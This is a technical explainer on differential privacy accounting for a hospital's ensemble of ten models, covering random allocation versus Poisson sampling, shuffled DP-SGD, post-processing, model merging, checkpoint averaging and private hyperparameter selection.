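The hospital can randomly assign patients to its ten models in two ways. It can draw a separate Poisson sample for each model with q = 1/10, or it can roll a ten-sided die for each patient to put her record into one of ten parts. Either way, on average, a model gets 1,000 patients and a patient is used once. With separate samples, though, 35% of patients are never used and 26% are used more than once.

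Suppose every training algorithm has ε = 1 and δ = 0, with add/remove neighbours. Amplification reduces ε to 0.159 for each separate sample, and ten of these add up to 1.59. Parallel composition gives ε = 1 for the split.

Both figures are upper bounds, and neither fully accounts for the privacy gained by keeping the assignment secret. Parallel composition would give the same bound even if the hospital published who went into which part. Amplification does use the secrecy of each sample, but simple addition then assumes that all ten models reach their worst-case privacy loss at once.

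A joint analysis uses the actual loss. Let l_i be the log-likelihood ratio of model i's output with x in its training data against without. The total privacy loss is

Σ ln(1 − q + q·e^(l_i)) for separate samples, and

ln((e^(l₁) + … + e^(l_N))/N) for the split.

If every l_i equals 1, these formulas again give 1.59 and 1. The worst algorithm for ε = 1 can produce that outcome, so neither value can be lowered at δ = 0. However, the outcome requires all ten outputs to point to D, although most of the models never saw x. With x in the data, this happens in about one run in 100,000 for separate samples and one in 186,000 for the split, so even a small δ can cover much of that risk.

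With Gaussian noise, the improvement is larger. Suppose again that each model has the privacy loss of one Gaussian release that just satisfies (1, 10⁻⁶). The joint guarantees at δ = 10⁻⁶ are:

| Design | Simple bound on ε | ε from the joint loss distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate samples, q = 1/10 | 1.59 | 0.34 |
| One random split, assignment secret | 1 | 0.30 |

An officer who runs a modern accountant on the separate samples but uses only parallel composition for the split would compare 0.34 for the samples with 1 for the split, and wrongly choose the samples. The split is better under the simple bounds for both designs, and also under the full analysis of both, though the difference is then almost zero.

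With very little noise, the order can reverse, making separate samples more private than the split. If the noise is a quarter of the sensitivity, the split needs a δ of at least 0.81 at ε = 1. Separate samples never need more than 0.65, the probability that a given patient is in at least one of them. Overlapping samples had the same advantage without noise, also only at values of δ that no hospital should accept.

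### Allocating each record to a random step

The formula for the split comes from *Efficient privacy loss accounting for subsampling and random allocation* (Feldman and Shenfeld, 2026). Random allocation assigns each record to k of t steps, chosen at random and independently of the other records. A step can be one batch of DP-SGD or the whole training of one model, and the hospital's die is the case k = 1 and t = 10. The proof also allows each step to depend on the results of earlier ones.

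For add/remove neighbours, Feldman and Shenfeld's method starts from the privacy loss distribution of a single step. Ordinary composition adds losses, while random allocation averages their exponentials, e^(l_i), so the software has to convolve the distributions of these exponentials. They cover such an enormous range that an evenly spaced grid fine enough for a fast Fourier transform is often too large. Feldman and Shenfeld instead use a grid with constant ratios between its points and double the number of steps at each convolution. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) looks for a faster method, because some training schemes need thousands of compositions inside each of more than ten thousand updates.

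Earlier analyses of random allocation usually gave an ε up to 20% higher than that of Poisson sampling. Feldman and Shenfeld's bounds for random allocation are never worse than those for Poisson sampling in their plotted comparisons for k = 1, with Gaussian noise and δ = 10⁻⁶. Feldman and Shenfeld still describe the two schemes as "generally incomparable", which agrees with the reversal at very low noise.

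For k above 1, they show that the scheme is at least as private as k separate allocations, each to one of t/k steps (rounded down). *Less Random, More Private* (Dong and Özgür, 2026) analyzes the scheme directly. It simulates many training outputs and calculates the exact likelihood ratio for each, using a recursion instead of summing over all possible sets of k steps. A small part of δ covers the chance that the simulation gives a misleading result.

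They compare the noise needed for ε = 8 and δ = 8.33 × 10⁻⁶ when each record takes part in 3 of 176 steps. They use zero-out neighbours, where a blank record that contributes nothing replaces the real one.

| Sampling | Accounting method | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson, rate 3/176 | Privacy loss distribution | 0.560 |
| Exactly 3 steps | RDP | 0.588 |
| Exactly 3 steps | Three allocations to one of 58 steps | 0.521 |
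| Exactly 3 steps | Simulation | 0.506 |

Under RDP, the fixed number of steps looks worse than Poisson sampling, but the simulation shows that it can need less noise. The largest reduction in more than 60 configurations is 9.6%. At ε = 1.26, with 10 of 1,000 steps, the noise falls by only about 3%, from 1.22 to 1.18.

Assigning each record to a fixed number of random steps is less random than Poisson sampling, but more private. When noise is low, the privacy loss depends mainly on how often a record took part. Under Poisson sampling at a rate of 3/176, about 8% of records take part in six or more steps, and their high losses determine δ. Another 5% never take part, but that doesn't protect the records that take part often. When noise is high, the loss depends mainly on the average participation in each step, which is the same under both schemes, so the difference vanishes. Dong and Özgür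 conclude that, among schemes that assign records independently, a fixed number of uniformly random steps is optimal at both extremes. For noise levels in between, the evidence for this is numerical.

Training can also use each record exactly k times by using it once in each of k epochs. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) studies this version, with a new random allocation in each epoch. With 195 steps split into five epochs, a record has about 90 million possible schedules, compared with 2.2 billion if its five steps can fall anywhere. According to Dong and Özgür, having fewer possible schedules weakens the guarantee at low noise. An accountant for one version therefore doesn't give the exact guarantee for the other.

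Sources disagree about whether the fixed number of steps gives better accuracy than Poisson sampling, but in either case it is no less accurate. Dong and Özgür report that the two methods give indistinguishable results with the same noise. Feldman and Shenfeld cite earlier experiments in which allocating each record to one batch per epoch was noticeably more accurate than Poisson sampling.

### Splitting the model as well as the data

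The secret can also be which part of a model a record helped to train. *Leveraging Randomness in Model and Data Partitioning for Privacy Amplification* (Dong, Chen and Ozgur, 2025) divides a model's weights into d separate parts. At each training step, each record is randomly assigned to one part and contributes a clipped gradient to that part only. The attacker may know how the weights are divided, but not which part each record was assigned to.

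Under add/remove, the analysis is the same as for allocating a record to one of d steps. At order α = 2, the RDP value of one training step is

ln(1 + (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/d),

compared with 1/σ² if the analyst ignores the random choice. With σ = 1 and eight parts, it falls from 1 to 0.19. At order 10 the improvement is smaller, from 5 to about 3, because high orders depend mostly on the rare outcomes that reveal the part.

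An ensemble fits this scheme if the engineers treat the ten base models as ten parts of one model. They would then pick a base model at random for each patient's record at every step, so over a long training run the record would contribute to all ten. A record assigned by the die stays with one model throughout training.

Some networks lose accuracy if every layer is split. Dong and colleagues therefore also allow splitting only the middle layers, while training the first and last layers in full on each record. They clip the two portions separately and add their RDP values. For a network of 44 million weights at (8, 10⁻⁵), counting the random choice allowed less noise and gave higher validation accuracy than the usual accounting.

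Dropout, which switches off random units of the network for each training example, is another special case. At a rate of one half, it has the same guarantee as d = 2. At σ = 1 and order 2, the RDP value of the affected layers is 0.62 instead of 1. Engineers who already use dropout at that rate can report this lower value if they clip those layers separately and keep each record's dropout pattern secret.

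### When all the parts must be the same size

Assigning each patient to a part by rolling a die gives parts of slightly different sizes. With 10,000 patients and ten parts, the standard deviation of a part's size is 30. Engineers often prefer to shuffle the records and cut the list into equal parts, but then the assignments are no longer independent. An attacker who knows where the other 9,999 patients went can work out the last patient's part, because only one part is one patient short.

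Schuchardt and colleagues analyse the smallest case, in which a dataset is randomly permuted and cut in half. The same algorithm runs on each half, and the second run must not depend on the result of the first. Two datasets are neighbours if replacing one record turns one into the other. As in parallel composition, the two runs together have the same RDP guarantee as one run.

Their better bound also uses the fact that the attacker doesn't know which half. It compares two mixtures, each an equal blend of the case where the record is in the first half and the case where it is in the second. In their example, each run publishes a value that is either 0 or 1, plus Gaussian noise. For σ = 1, their bounds give these RDP values at order 2:

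| Method | RDP value at order 2 |
|---|---|
| Permuted halves, ignoring the secret | 1 |
| Two independent samples of half the data | 0.71 |
| Permuted halves, counting the secret | 0.62 |

At σ = 5, the last two values are almost equal, at 0.0203 and 0.0202.

This gain depends on every published value being 0 or 1. Suppose one half could have a value of 1,000 and the other a value of 0 or 1 depending on the record. An observer could then tell from the outputs which half contained the record, and the RDP value would return to 1. Sums of gradients over large batches can differ by that much, so the result for halves does not apply to ordinary training.

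### Shuffled batches in DP-SGD

The same weakness affects most private training in practice, because engineers normally shuffle the records for DP-SGD, as Abadi and colleagues did, but report the guarantee for Poisson sampling. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple case in which this matters, with zero-out neighbours. Record x contributes +1 to its batch, and all the other records contribute −1. A batch of b records therefore sums to −b without x, −b + 2 with x, and −b + 1 if a blank replaces x. The batch containing x or the blank differs from the rest in either case, so the attacker can tell which batch to examine.

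In one epoch of 10,000 batches with σ = 0.4, an attacker can check whether any noisy sum exceeds −b by more than 2.18. A sum does so in 33% of runs with x and 0.18% of runs with the blank. At ε = 4, δ must therefore be at least 0.33 − e⁴ × 0.0018, or about 0.23. Poisson sampling with the same noise and average batch size has a δ of about 10⁻⁵ at ε = 4. Reporting those values for the shuffled run would imply that an attack with a 0.18% false positive rate has a true positive rate of at most 10%, but this attack achieves 33%.

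Shuffling again before each epoch does not remove the problem, and nobody has an exact privacy analysis for either version. Feldman and Shenfeld say there is no practical way to calculate the guarantee of shuffled DP-SGD with Gaussian noise. Chua and colleagues only prove limits on how strong that guarantee can be. Even when they treated those limits as the true guarantee, which favors shuffling, training with shuffling was less accurate than training with Poisson sampling at small ε. With equal noise, the accuracy was similar.

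Poisson batches vary in size, which is inconvenient for hardware that expects a fixed shape. Chua and colleagues set a maximum size, fill smaller batches with zero-weight dummy records and drop random records from larger ones. The rare overflows add a little to δ. Engineers also have to divide the summed gradients by the target batch size, because the actual size would reveal something about who is in the batch.

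Mixing up accountants can also cause errors when there is no shuffling. Dong and Özgür's σ = 0.506 applies when each record is used in exactly three steps, so engineers who used it with Poisson batches would miss their target of ε = 8.

The guarantee the officer can report for the hospital's ten models depends on how the engineers split the patients. If they shuffled the patients and cut the list into equal parts, she can use parallel composition with zero-out neighbours and report (1, 10⁻⁶). If they rolled a die to assign each patient, she can report (0.30, 10⁻⁶) under add/remove for models with the Gaussian loss described above. The lower figure holds only if the hospital keeps both the assignments and the exact size of each part secret. *Counting on Dummies* (2026) covers the case where an attacker can see such counts, and adds dummy records to mask them.

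## Computing on finished models without further privacy loss

Once the officer has a guarantee for the ten models, the engineers may want to average them into one, compress the result or train a smaller model to imitate it. None of this adds to ε or δ, as long as it uses only the models and public information. This follows from the post-processing theorem: if M is (ε, δ)-differentially private and f is any function, deterministic or randomized, that does not use the private data, then f(M(D)) is also (ε, δ)-differentially private.

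### The proof

Suppose f is deterministic. Take any set S of final outputs, and let T be the set of all models that f turns into a member of S. This T is the preimage of S. The final output is in S exactly when the model is in T, so

Pr[f(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ T]
≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ
= e^ε · Pr[f(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ.

The inequality is the definition of differential privacy applied to T, since the definition covers every set of models.

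A randomized f also draws a random value r, independently of the data and the training noise. For any fixed r, f is deterministic, so the inequality holds. Averaging both sides over r preserves the inequality because r has the same distribution for D and D′. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) makes essentially the same argument by treating a randomized function as a weighted mixture of deterministic ones.

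The argument works for every pair (ε, δ) that M satisfies, so the whole privacy profile carries over. RDP values cannot rise either.

Post-processing can lower the privacy parameters. For example, a function that ignores the model and returns a constant is perfectly private. A more useful example is the randomized step in *Purifying Approximate Differential Privacy with Randomized Post-processing* (2025), which takes the output of DP-SGD, with its positive δ, and returns a model with δ = 0. For convex losses over a bounded set of weights, this model is nearly as accurate as one from the best possible method with pure differential privacy.

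### A test for any step

Engineers can easily break the condition on f by accident. The officer can check any step by asking whether someone with only the published output and public data could carry it out. If so, the step causes no further privacy loss. "Published output" means everything the guarantee covers, even if the hospital keeps some of it on its own servers.

Averaging the weights of the ten models passes the test, because the partner could do it. So does rounding the weights to save memory. *Differentially Private Model Merging* (Yin, Zaheer and Li, 2026) mentions more elaborate merging methods, such as TIES and Fisher-weighted averaging. TIES resolves conflicts between models using the sizes and signs of their weights, so it passes. Fisher-weighted averaging usually needs data to set how much each weight counts, and it fails if those data are the patients' records. Subtracting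 the training noise also fails, because the partner could not do it, although the engineers could if they had kept the random seed.

Distillation trains a new "student" model to reproduce the predictions of existing models. It passes the test if the inputs are public, such as a published set of X-rays, because the partner could run the ten models on those images and train the student on their predictions. It fails if the inputs are the hospital's own X-rays, even if the models supply all the labels, because the images themselves are private records.

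Suppose the engineers give the more accurate models more weight in an ensemble, and fit those weights on the patients' records. The partner could not do this, so the fitting needs its own privacy guarantee. In a similar case, *Post-processing Private Synthetic Data for Improving Utility on Selected Measures* (2023) starts from a synthetic dataset with an (ε, δ) guarantee and resamples it to match chosen statistics of the real data. The resampling adds no privacy loss beyond that of measuring the statistics. If the measurement is (ε_post, δ_post)-private, the final dataset is (ε + ε_post, δ + δ_post)-private.

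The same sum applies to ensemble weights. If the ten models together have a guarantee of (3.1, 10⁻⁵) and the fitting algorithm has (0.5, 10⁻⁶), the weighted ensemble has (3.6, 1.1 × 10⁻⁵). Fitting the weights without noise could leave no useful guarantee, because the weights would be an exact function of the records and the models. An attacker who has the models and the weights and knows every record but one can check which value of the last record gives those weights. The engineers could also fit the weights privately on patients they had kept out of training, and parallel composition would then replace the sum with a maximum.

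Normalization statistics are easier to overlook. Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale their inputs using stored averages from the training data. After someone merges two such networks, the stored averages no longer fit, so they usually recompute them by running the training data through the merged network. This uses no gradients or labels, but the new averages depend on every patient's data, so the step is not post-processing. Recomputing the averages from public images would be. In *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) avoid the issue by replacing batch normalization. Their CIFAR networks use group normalization, which computes averages from one image at a time and stores none of them.

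### What a merged model inherits

Post-processing adds no privacy loss. A merged model is computed from all ten base models, so it has the guarantee of their joint release. If the engineers trained each model on all 10,000 patients with a (1, 10⁻⁶) guarantee, they must report a weaker guarantee for the average: (10, 10⁻⁵) by simple addition, or about (3.1, 10⁻⁵) if every model has the Gaussian privacy loss from the earlier example. The joint release, and therefore the merged model, has the guarantee of a single model only when the models are trained on disjoint groups of patients.

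It is tempting to think that averaging must hide something, since one model comes out where ten went in. Sometimes it hides nothing. Suppose N releases publish the same statistic, each with its own Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, and one record can change the statistic by at most Δ. The RDP value of one release at order α is αΔ²/(2s²). In the average of the N releases, the noise has variance s²/N, while one record can still change the statistic by Δ. The RDP value of the average is therefore

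αΔ²/(2s²/N) = N · αΔ²/(2s²),

which is exactly the sum of the N separate values.

The match is not peculiar to RDP. Let m and m′ be the values of the statistic under D and D′, let θ₁ to θ_N be the published numbers, and let θ̄ be their average. The total privacy loss of the joint release is

Σ[(θ_i − m′)² − (θ_i − m)²]/(2s²) = N(m − m′)(2θ̄ − m − m′)/(2s²).

The right-hand side depends on the N numbers only through θ̄. An attacker who sees the average can therefore compute the same loss as one who sees all N numbers, so averaging does not reduce the privacy loss. It makes the published value more accurate by a factor of √N, and a single release with that accuracy would have the same privacy loss.

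Publishing one of the N releases at random loses much less privacy than publishing their average. The releases all have the same distribution, so a randomly chosen one has it too and carries the same privacy guarantee as a single release. In the hospital's example, the average of ten has ε ≈ 3.1 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and a random one has ε ≈ 0.87. The hospital must keep the other nine secret and must not let the data influence the choice. If it later publishes another randomly chosen model, the officer has to compose the two releases.

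### Merging to meet a new privacy target

Yin and colleagues study whether these two operations, random selection and averaging, can merge existing models into one that meets a new privacy target (ε′, δ′). Suppose a hospital has already trained several models on the same patients, some more private than others, and a regulator then sets a limit that lies between their guarantees. If the merged model met the limit, the hospital would save the time and computing power needed to train a new one.

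It can always publish the most private model and ignore the rest. Yin and colleagues prove that it can hardly do better if the merging rule uses only the finished weights and the guarantees. Let the two models have ε₁ < ε′ < ε₂ and the same δ. If changing the less private model can change the distribution of the merged output by a total variation distance of more than

(δ′ + e^(ε′) − 1)(e^(ε₂) + 1) / (e^(ε₂+ε′) + δe^(ε′) + δ − 1),

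then the rule misses the target for some pair of training algorithms.

The proof uses an extreme pair of algorithms. The more private one always returns the same model, whatever the data, while the less private one returns either model a or model b. With ε₂ = 3 and δ = 0, the less private algorithm returns a with probability 95% under D and 5% under D′. If a deterministic rule turns a and b into different merged models, an observer can tell which one was used, so the merged model also has ε = 3. A deterministic rule changes its output either completely or not at all, so the distance is 1 or 0. For δ′ = δ, the threshold is always below 1, and it is about 0.68 for a target of ε′ = 1. Any deterministic rule that uses the less private model, including every weighted average, therefore fails for some pair of algorithms.

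A rule can fail even when the distance is below the threshold. Suppose it publishes the less private model with probability 10% and the other model otherwise. The distance is only 0.1, but with the same extreme pair, the merged output satisfies ε = 1 only with a δ of about 0.08.

A merging rule can also use the less private model if it adds enough noise, since that noise protects the patients however the model was trained. For a network with millions of weights, that much noise would usually make the model useless. Yin and colleagues instead let the merging rule depend on how the engineers trained the models.

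### Choosing one model at random

For random selection, the analyst needs only the models' privacy profiles. Let model i have probability π_i, and let δ_i(ε) be the δ that it needs at a given ε. The published model then needs at most

δ(ε) = Σ π_i δ_i(ε).

To prove this, let S be any set of models. Under both D and D′, the probability that the chosen model is in S is the average of the separate models' probabilities, with the same weights π_i. The probability under D minus e^ε times the probability under D′ is therefore the weighted average of the same difference for each model, which is at most δ_i(ε) for model i. The bound holds even if the hospital reveals which model it picked. If all the models satisfy the same (ε, δ), so does the random choice, even if the engineers used different training algorithms.

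With RDP, the corresponding bound at order α is

ln(Σ π_i e^((α−1)r_i)) / (α − 1),

where r_i is the RDP value of model i. It never exceeds the largest r_i. Neither bound requires the models to be independent of one another, because only one of them leaves the hospital.

The expected accuracy is the weighted average of the models' accuracies, so the hospital would like to give the less private, more accurate models as much probability as the target allows, which is often very little. One of Yin and colleagues' experiments includes two MNIST models with noise levels σ = 32 and σ = 64, each trained for 20 steps on the full dataset. Under replace-one, the exact Gaussian formula gives them ε ≈ 1.05 and ε ≈ 0.49 at δ = 10⁻⁵. To reach a target of ε = 0.75 at the same δ, the hospital could choose the σ = 32 model only about 2% of the time, because at ε = 0.75 that model alone has a δ of 4.5 × 10⁻⁴,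 45 times the target. Choosing each model half the time would lower ε only from 1.05 to about 1.00.

### Averaging when only the guarantees are known

By post-processing, releasing a weighted average Σλ_iθ_i with positive weights loses at most as much privacy as releasing all N models together. An analyst who knows only the models' privacy profiles cannot improve on this bound. Yin and colleagues show this with models that each use a separate block of parameters. Model 1 is zero outside the first block, model 2 is zero outside the second, and so on. The merged model then contains each model's block multiplied by a known λ_i, so anyone can divide by λ_i and recover all N models.

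Real networks do not divide up their weights like this, but no (ε, δ) pair, RDP curve or privacy loss distribution rules it out. The same information gives a much better bound for random selection, because the hospital never releases the other models in any form.

With Gaussian noise, the comparison reverses. Yin and colleagues take two releases of the same average with different noise levels, and compare choosing one at random with taking a weighted average that has the same variance. The weighted average is at least as private at any given RDP order, provided that one record's effect is small enough compared with the noise. For a small effect Δ, the RDP value is close to (α/2)JΔ², where J is the Fisher information of the published number, a measure of how sharply its distribution responds to a shift. The Gaussian has the smallest J of all distributions with a given variance, and the weighted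 average of two Gaussian releases is Gaussian, whereas a random choice between them is a mixture. In a simulation with 100 random numbers clipped to [−1, 1], the weighted average gave smaller errors than random selection throughout.

### Averaging independent runs of DP-SGD

Yin and colleagues extend this advantage to neural networks, under the assumption that the engineers trained the models with separate runs of DP-SGD that used the full dataset at every step. In one step, model i moves by its learning rate η_i times a clipped gradient plus noise of standard deviation σ_iC_i. The merged model moves by the weighted sum of these updates. The effects of one record add up directly, and the independent noises add up through their variances, so that

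Δ_λ = Σ λ_iη_iΔ_i and s_λ² = Σ (λ_iη_iσ_iC_i)²,

where Δ_i is the most that the data can change the gradient of model i. The RDP value of one step is then at most αΔ_λ²/(2s_λ²), and the values for all steps add up. The analyst can also convolve the corresponding Gaussian privacy loss distributions.

If the N models have the same settings and equal weights, Δ_λ/s_λ is √N times its value for one model, and the bound is the same as for the joint release. The hospital's ten equal models therefore gain nothing from this theorem. It helps only when the models or their weights differ. The following values are for the two MNIST models above, which have the same learning rate and clipping length, at δ = 10⁻⁵:

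| What the hospital publishes | ε |
|---|---|
| The model with σ = 64 | 0.49 |
| The equal-weight average, by Yin and colleagues' bound | 0.93 |
| One of the two, each with probability ½ | 1.00 |
| The model with σ = 32 | 1.05 |
| Both models | 1.18 |

By this bound, the average is less private than the σ = 64 model but more private than the σ = 32 model, because the noisier model adds considerable noise. To reach ε = 0.75, the hospital could give the σ = 32 model about a third of the weight in the average, but under random selection it could pick that model only 2% of the time.

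However, the proof has a gap that affects ordinary DP-SGD. It assumes the attacker has seen the merged weights after the previous step but not the individual models. Those hidden models can differ between D and D′, and so can their gradients, even on records that both datasets share. To limit the difference, the proof assumes that the whole gradient of model i has length at most C_i, which makes Δ_i = 2C_i. But DP-SGD clips the gradient of each record to C_i, so the sum over 60,000 records can be as long as 60,000 C_i. Replacing one record changes this sum by at most 2C_i if the model is the same under D and D′, but two different models can have very different sums.

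Clipping the whole gradient to C_i would close the gap, but noise with a standard deviation of 32C_i in every weight would then drown out the gradient. Yin and colleagues instead clipped each record's gradient in their experiments, so an officer who wants a proven figure for the average of the two MNIST models should use the joint release, with ε = 1.18. Yin and colleagues name a different limitation, that the theorem does not cover training on random batches. Most DP-SGD runs use random batches, so the joint release is the bound to report for them too.

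### Accuracy of merged models

The MNIST experiment merged three logistic regression classifiers. Two used σ = 32 with different clipping lengths, and the third used σ = 64. Clipping length affects accuracy but not the privacy guarantee of each separate model. Under Yin and colleagues' accounting, averaging was generally more accurate than random selection at the same ε.

For CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues split the 50,000 training images in half. They trained a network on one half without privacy, then fine-tuned several copies of it on the other half with DP-SGD, so the privacy guarantee covers only the second half. Some merged networks were more accurate than every network that went into them. They suggest that the common starting point kept the copies similar enough for averaging to cancel some of the noise. They used a single random seed in all their experiments, so they did not measure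 how much these gains vary from run to run.

Averaging can also damage a model. In *When Privacy Hurts Mergeability*, Liu and colleagues found that private fine-tuning makes models harder to merge. Noise and clipping can leave a model in a region of high curvature, where small changes to its weights raise the error steeply, and they push the models further from their common starting point. To a first approximation, merging raises the error by half the largest curvature times the squared distance between a model and the merged one. The remedy includes a term that pulls the weights back towards the public starting point, which uses no private data and so adds no privacy loss. It also trains for flatter regions, which requires a second noisy gradient at every step that the privacy accounting must include.

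### Averaging checkpoints of one run

DP-SGD produces a new set of weights after every step, and engineers usually save some of them as checkpoints. The usual accounting composes the guarantees of all the steps, assuming that the attacker sees the weights after each one, so the guarantee covers every intermediate model as well as the last, as De and colleagues point out. Averaging 200 checkpoints from one run therefore adds no privacy loss. *How to DP-fy ML* recommends averaging checkpoints as an extremely simple way to improve a private model that takes little compute. If the 200 models come from separate runs, averaging them incurs the same privacy loss as releasing them all. An analysis that obtained a smaller ε by assuming that the attacker sees only the final weights would not cover the checkpoints, so averaging them would need a new analysis.

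Averaging checkpoints cannot make the guarantee better than that of the latest one, at least not by standard accounting. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be checkpoints from steps t₁ and t₂, with t₁ earlier. Their weighted average is

λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂ = θ₁ + (1 − λ)(θ₂ − θ₁).

Since θ₂ − θ₁ is the sum of all the updates between the two steps, averaging in effect multiplies those updates by 1 − λ. This is equivalent to lowering the learning rate, and the privacy loss of a DP-SGD step does not depend on the learning rate. Yin and colleagues' tighter bound for averages does not apply, because checkpoints from one run share most of their noise. Random selection still works because it does not require the checkpoints to be independent. It gave a range of intermediate guarantees with a favourable trade-off between accuracy and privacy in tests with checkpoints from steps 1, 2 and 3 of an MNIST run and steps 12, 16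 and 20 of a CIFAR-10 run.

Checkpoint averaging can improve accuracy. De and colleagues introduced it to DP-SGD as one of several changes that together raised accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Recycling Scraps* (Shejwalkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) compares several versions, including the plain average of the last k checkpoints, a moving average that gives older checkpoints less and less weight, and the average or majority vote of the checkpoints' predictions. The engineers can apply all of these after training. They can also start each new training step from the average instead of the latest weights. This adds no privacy loss either, because composition allows every step to depend on the results of earlier ones.

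For convex losses, Shejwalkar and colleagues derive an upper bound on the averaged model's excess training loss that is smaller than the bound for the final model by a factor of log n. Earlier work showed that carefully chosen step sizes can remove this factor without averaging, but that requires changing the training algorithm, while averaging can be applied to a finished run.

The measured gains are modest but fairly consistent. The best version trained from the average of recent checkpoints:

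| Task | ε | Accuracy | Gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word on Stack Overflow | 8.2 | 22.74% | 0.46 points |
| Predicting the next word on Stack Overflow | 18.9 | 23.90% | 0.49 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 57.51% | about 1.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained on ImageNet | 1 | 76.18% | 0.67 points |

The Stack Overflow guarantees protect all of a user's posts. The models were trained with DP-FTRL, a relative of DP-SGD whose noise is correlated between steps. The same method gained 0.75 points on that task without any privacy, so cancelling privacy noise cannot fully explain the gains. The gains grew when the training data alternated between questions and answers, as it might when users in different time zones are active at different times. Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested a commercial model that predicts whether a click on an advertisement leads to a purchase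 or similar action. Its error measure, one minus the AUC, fell by 0.54%, which they consider very significant in ad ranking. That model had ε = 6 but δ = 1/n, well above the usual recommendation.

Checkpoints can also show how much a prediction depends on the noise. Training the model several times would measure this directly, but every private run uses more of the privacy budget. Shejwalkar and colleagues instead measure how much a prediction varies among the last few checkpoints of a single run. On Stack Overflow, confidence intervals from independent runs were never more than twice as wide as those from checkpoints. The hospital could use this method to flag patients whose predicted risk might have been quite different with other noise, though the method would tend to understate the uncertainty.

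Averaging itself adds no privacy loss, but choosing how to average may. De and colleagues took the decay rate of their moving average from non-private training. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that tuning it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 56.05% to 56.61% at ε = 1, and from 79.16% to 79.41% at ε = 8. Comparing decay rates on public data adds no privacy loss. If the engineers compare them on private records, the added loss can exceed the loss from training. For a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 1, a private search over an expected 72 combinations of training settings raises ε to 2.62. Including six decay rates in the search increases the expected number of combinations to 432 and raises ε to 2.98. Neither group includes the privacy loss from tuning in the ε values it reports for its experiments.

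## Choosing the best of many trained models

Engineers usually train several models with different hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, clipping length and batch size, then score the models and keep the best. Publishing only the best model can reveal as much as publishing all of them, and sometimes more, even though it seems much safer.

### Where the scores come from

If the engineers score the ten models on public data, choosing the best one is post-processing, because anyone who has the models could make the same choice. The chosen model then has the same guarantee as releasing all ten, about (3.1, 10⁻⁵) in the hospital's Gaussian example. The same holds if each training run outputs a noisy score along with its model and the run's guarantee covers both.

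The post-processing argument fails if the model is chosen by exact scores on private records. Suppose two public models, A and B, classify the same number of a hospital's 1,000 patients correctly. The hospital recommends the more accurate model, or A if they tie. Adding a patient whom only B classifies correctly changes the recommendation from A to B, so anyone who knows the other 1,000 records can tell whether that patient is in the data. Because the choice involves no randomness, it does not satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy for any finite ε unless δ is 1.

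Publishing even a single tuned setting can leak information about the training data. In *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, Papernot and Steinke (2021) trained a simple classifier on 40 artificial data points and tuned how heavily training penalizes misclassified points. When they added eight outliers, a value of about 8 gave the best accuracy, whereas without the outliers any increase made accuracy worse. The chosen value therefore shows whether the outliers were in the data. Engineers who tune without privacy and then report only the ε of one final DP-SGD run ignore this leak.

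Protecting the scores takes little noise. Liu and Talwar (2018), in *Private Selection from Private Candidates*, score models on held-out records and add Laplace noise. With 1,000 held-out patients, changing one patient's record changes a model's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, so Laplace noise of that scale makes each score differentially private with ε = 1 for those patients. The training algorithm's own privacy guarantee still covers the patients in the training data.

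### The best of ten can reveal as much as all ten

Suppose a training algorithm produces either a good or a poor model and reveals as much as ε = 1 allows. A run gives a good model 27% of the time if a certain patient is in the data (dataset D) and 73% of the time if she is not (D′).

Now the hospital trains ten models and publishes only the best. The published model is poor only if all ten are poor, so an attacker who sees a poor model learns the outcome of every run. All ten are poor with probability 0.731¹⁰, or 4.4%, under D and 0.269¹⁰, or about two in a million, under D′. The ratio is e¹⁰, so the one published model has ε = 10. Allowing a small δ barely lowers ε, as with the joint release of ten such models.

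Liu and Talwar give examples of this kind, as do Papernot and Steinke, proving that simple addition is tight for the best of a fixed number of runs when δ = 0. When each run has a small ε, the examples no longer show that addition is tight if a small δ is allowed. With 100 runs at ε = 0.1, the probability that all of them end badly is below 10⁻²⁷, which is smaller than any reasonable δ.

### Drawing the number of runs at random

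Liu and Talwar's remedy is to make the number of runs random:

1. Before looking at the data, fix a list of settings and a stopping probability γ.
2. Pick a setting at random from the list, train a model with it and score the model. This whole step must be ε-differentially private.
3. Stop with probability γ. Otherwise go back to step 2.
4. Publish the best model so far, with its setting and score. Keep the other models and the number of runs secret.

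The published result is 3ε-differentially private, no matter how many settings are on the list or how small γ is. The average number of runs is 1/γ.

In the example with good and poor models, γ = 0.1 gives ten runs on average. The search then ends with a poor model 21.4% of the time under D and 3.5% of the time under D′, which lowers ε from 10 to 1.8. But the search is less reliable, because it sometimes stops after one or two runs. Under D, it finds a good model 79% of the time, compared with 96% for exactly ten runs.

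The gain depends on keeping the number of runs secret. If an attacker learned from a computing invoice that a search with a poor result had taken ten runs, the ratio would be e¹⁰ again.

### Why random stopping works

Take any possible output y, meaning a particular model with its setting and score, and assume that no two outputs tie. Let p be the probability that one run produces y, p₀ the probability that it produces something better, and p₁ = p₀ + p the probability that it produces y or something better. With exactly N runs, the best is y with probability

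(1 − p₀)^N − (1 − p₁)^N.

Replacing D by D′ can change 1 − p₀ and 1 − p₁ by a factor of e^ε each, and the N-th power turns this into e^(Nε). Random stopping averages the expression over all possible N, with weights γ(1 − γ)^(N−1). The powers then form two geometric series, and the sum simplifies to

γp / ((γ + (1 − γ)p₀)(γ + (1 − γ)p₁)).

The expression no longer contains any powers, and each of p, p₀ and p₁ can change by at most a factor of e^ε, so the whole expression changes by at most a factor of e^(3ε).

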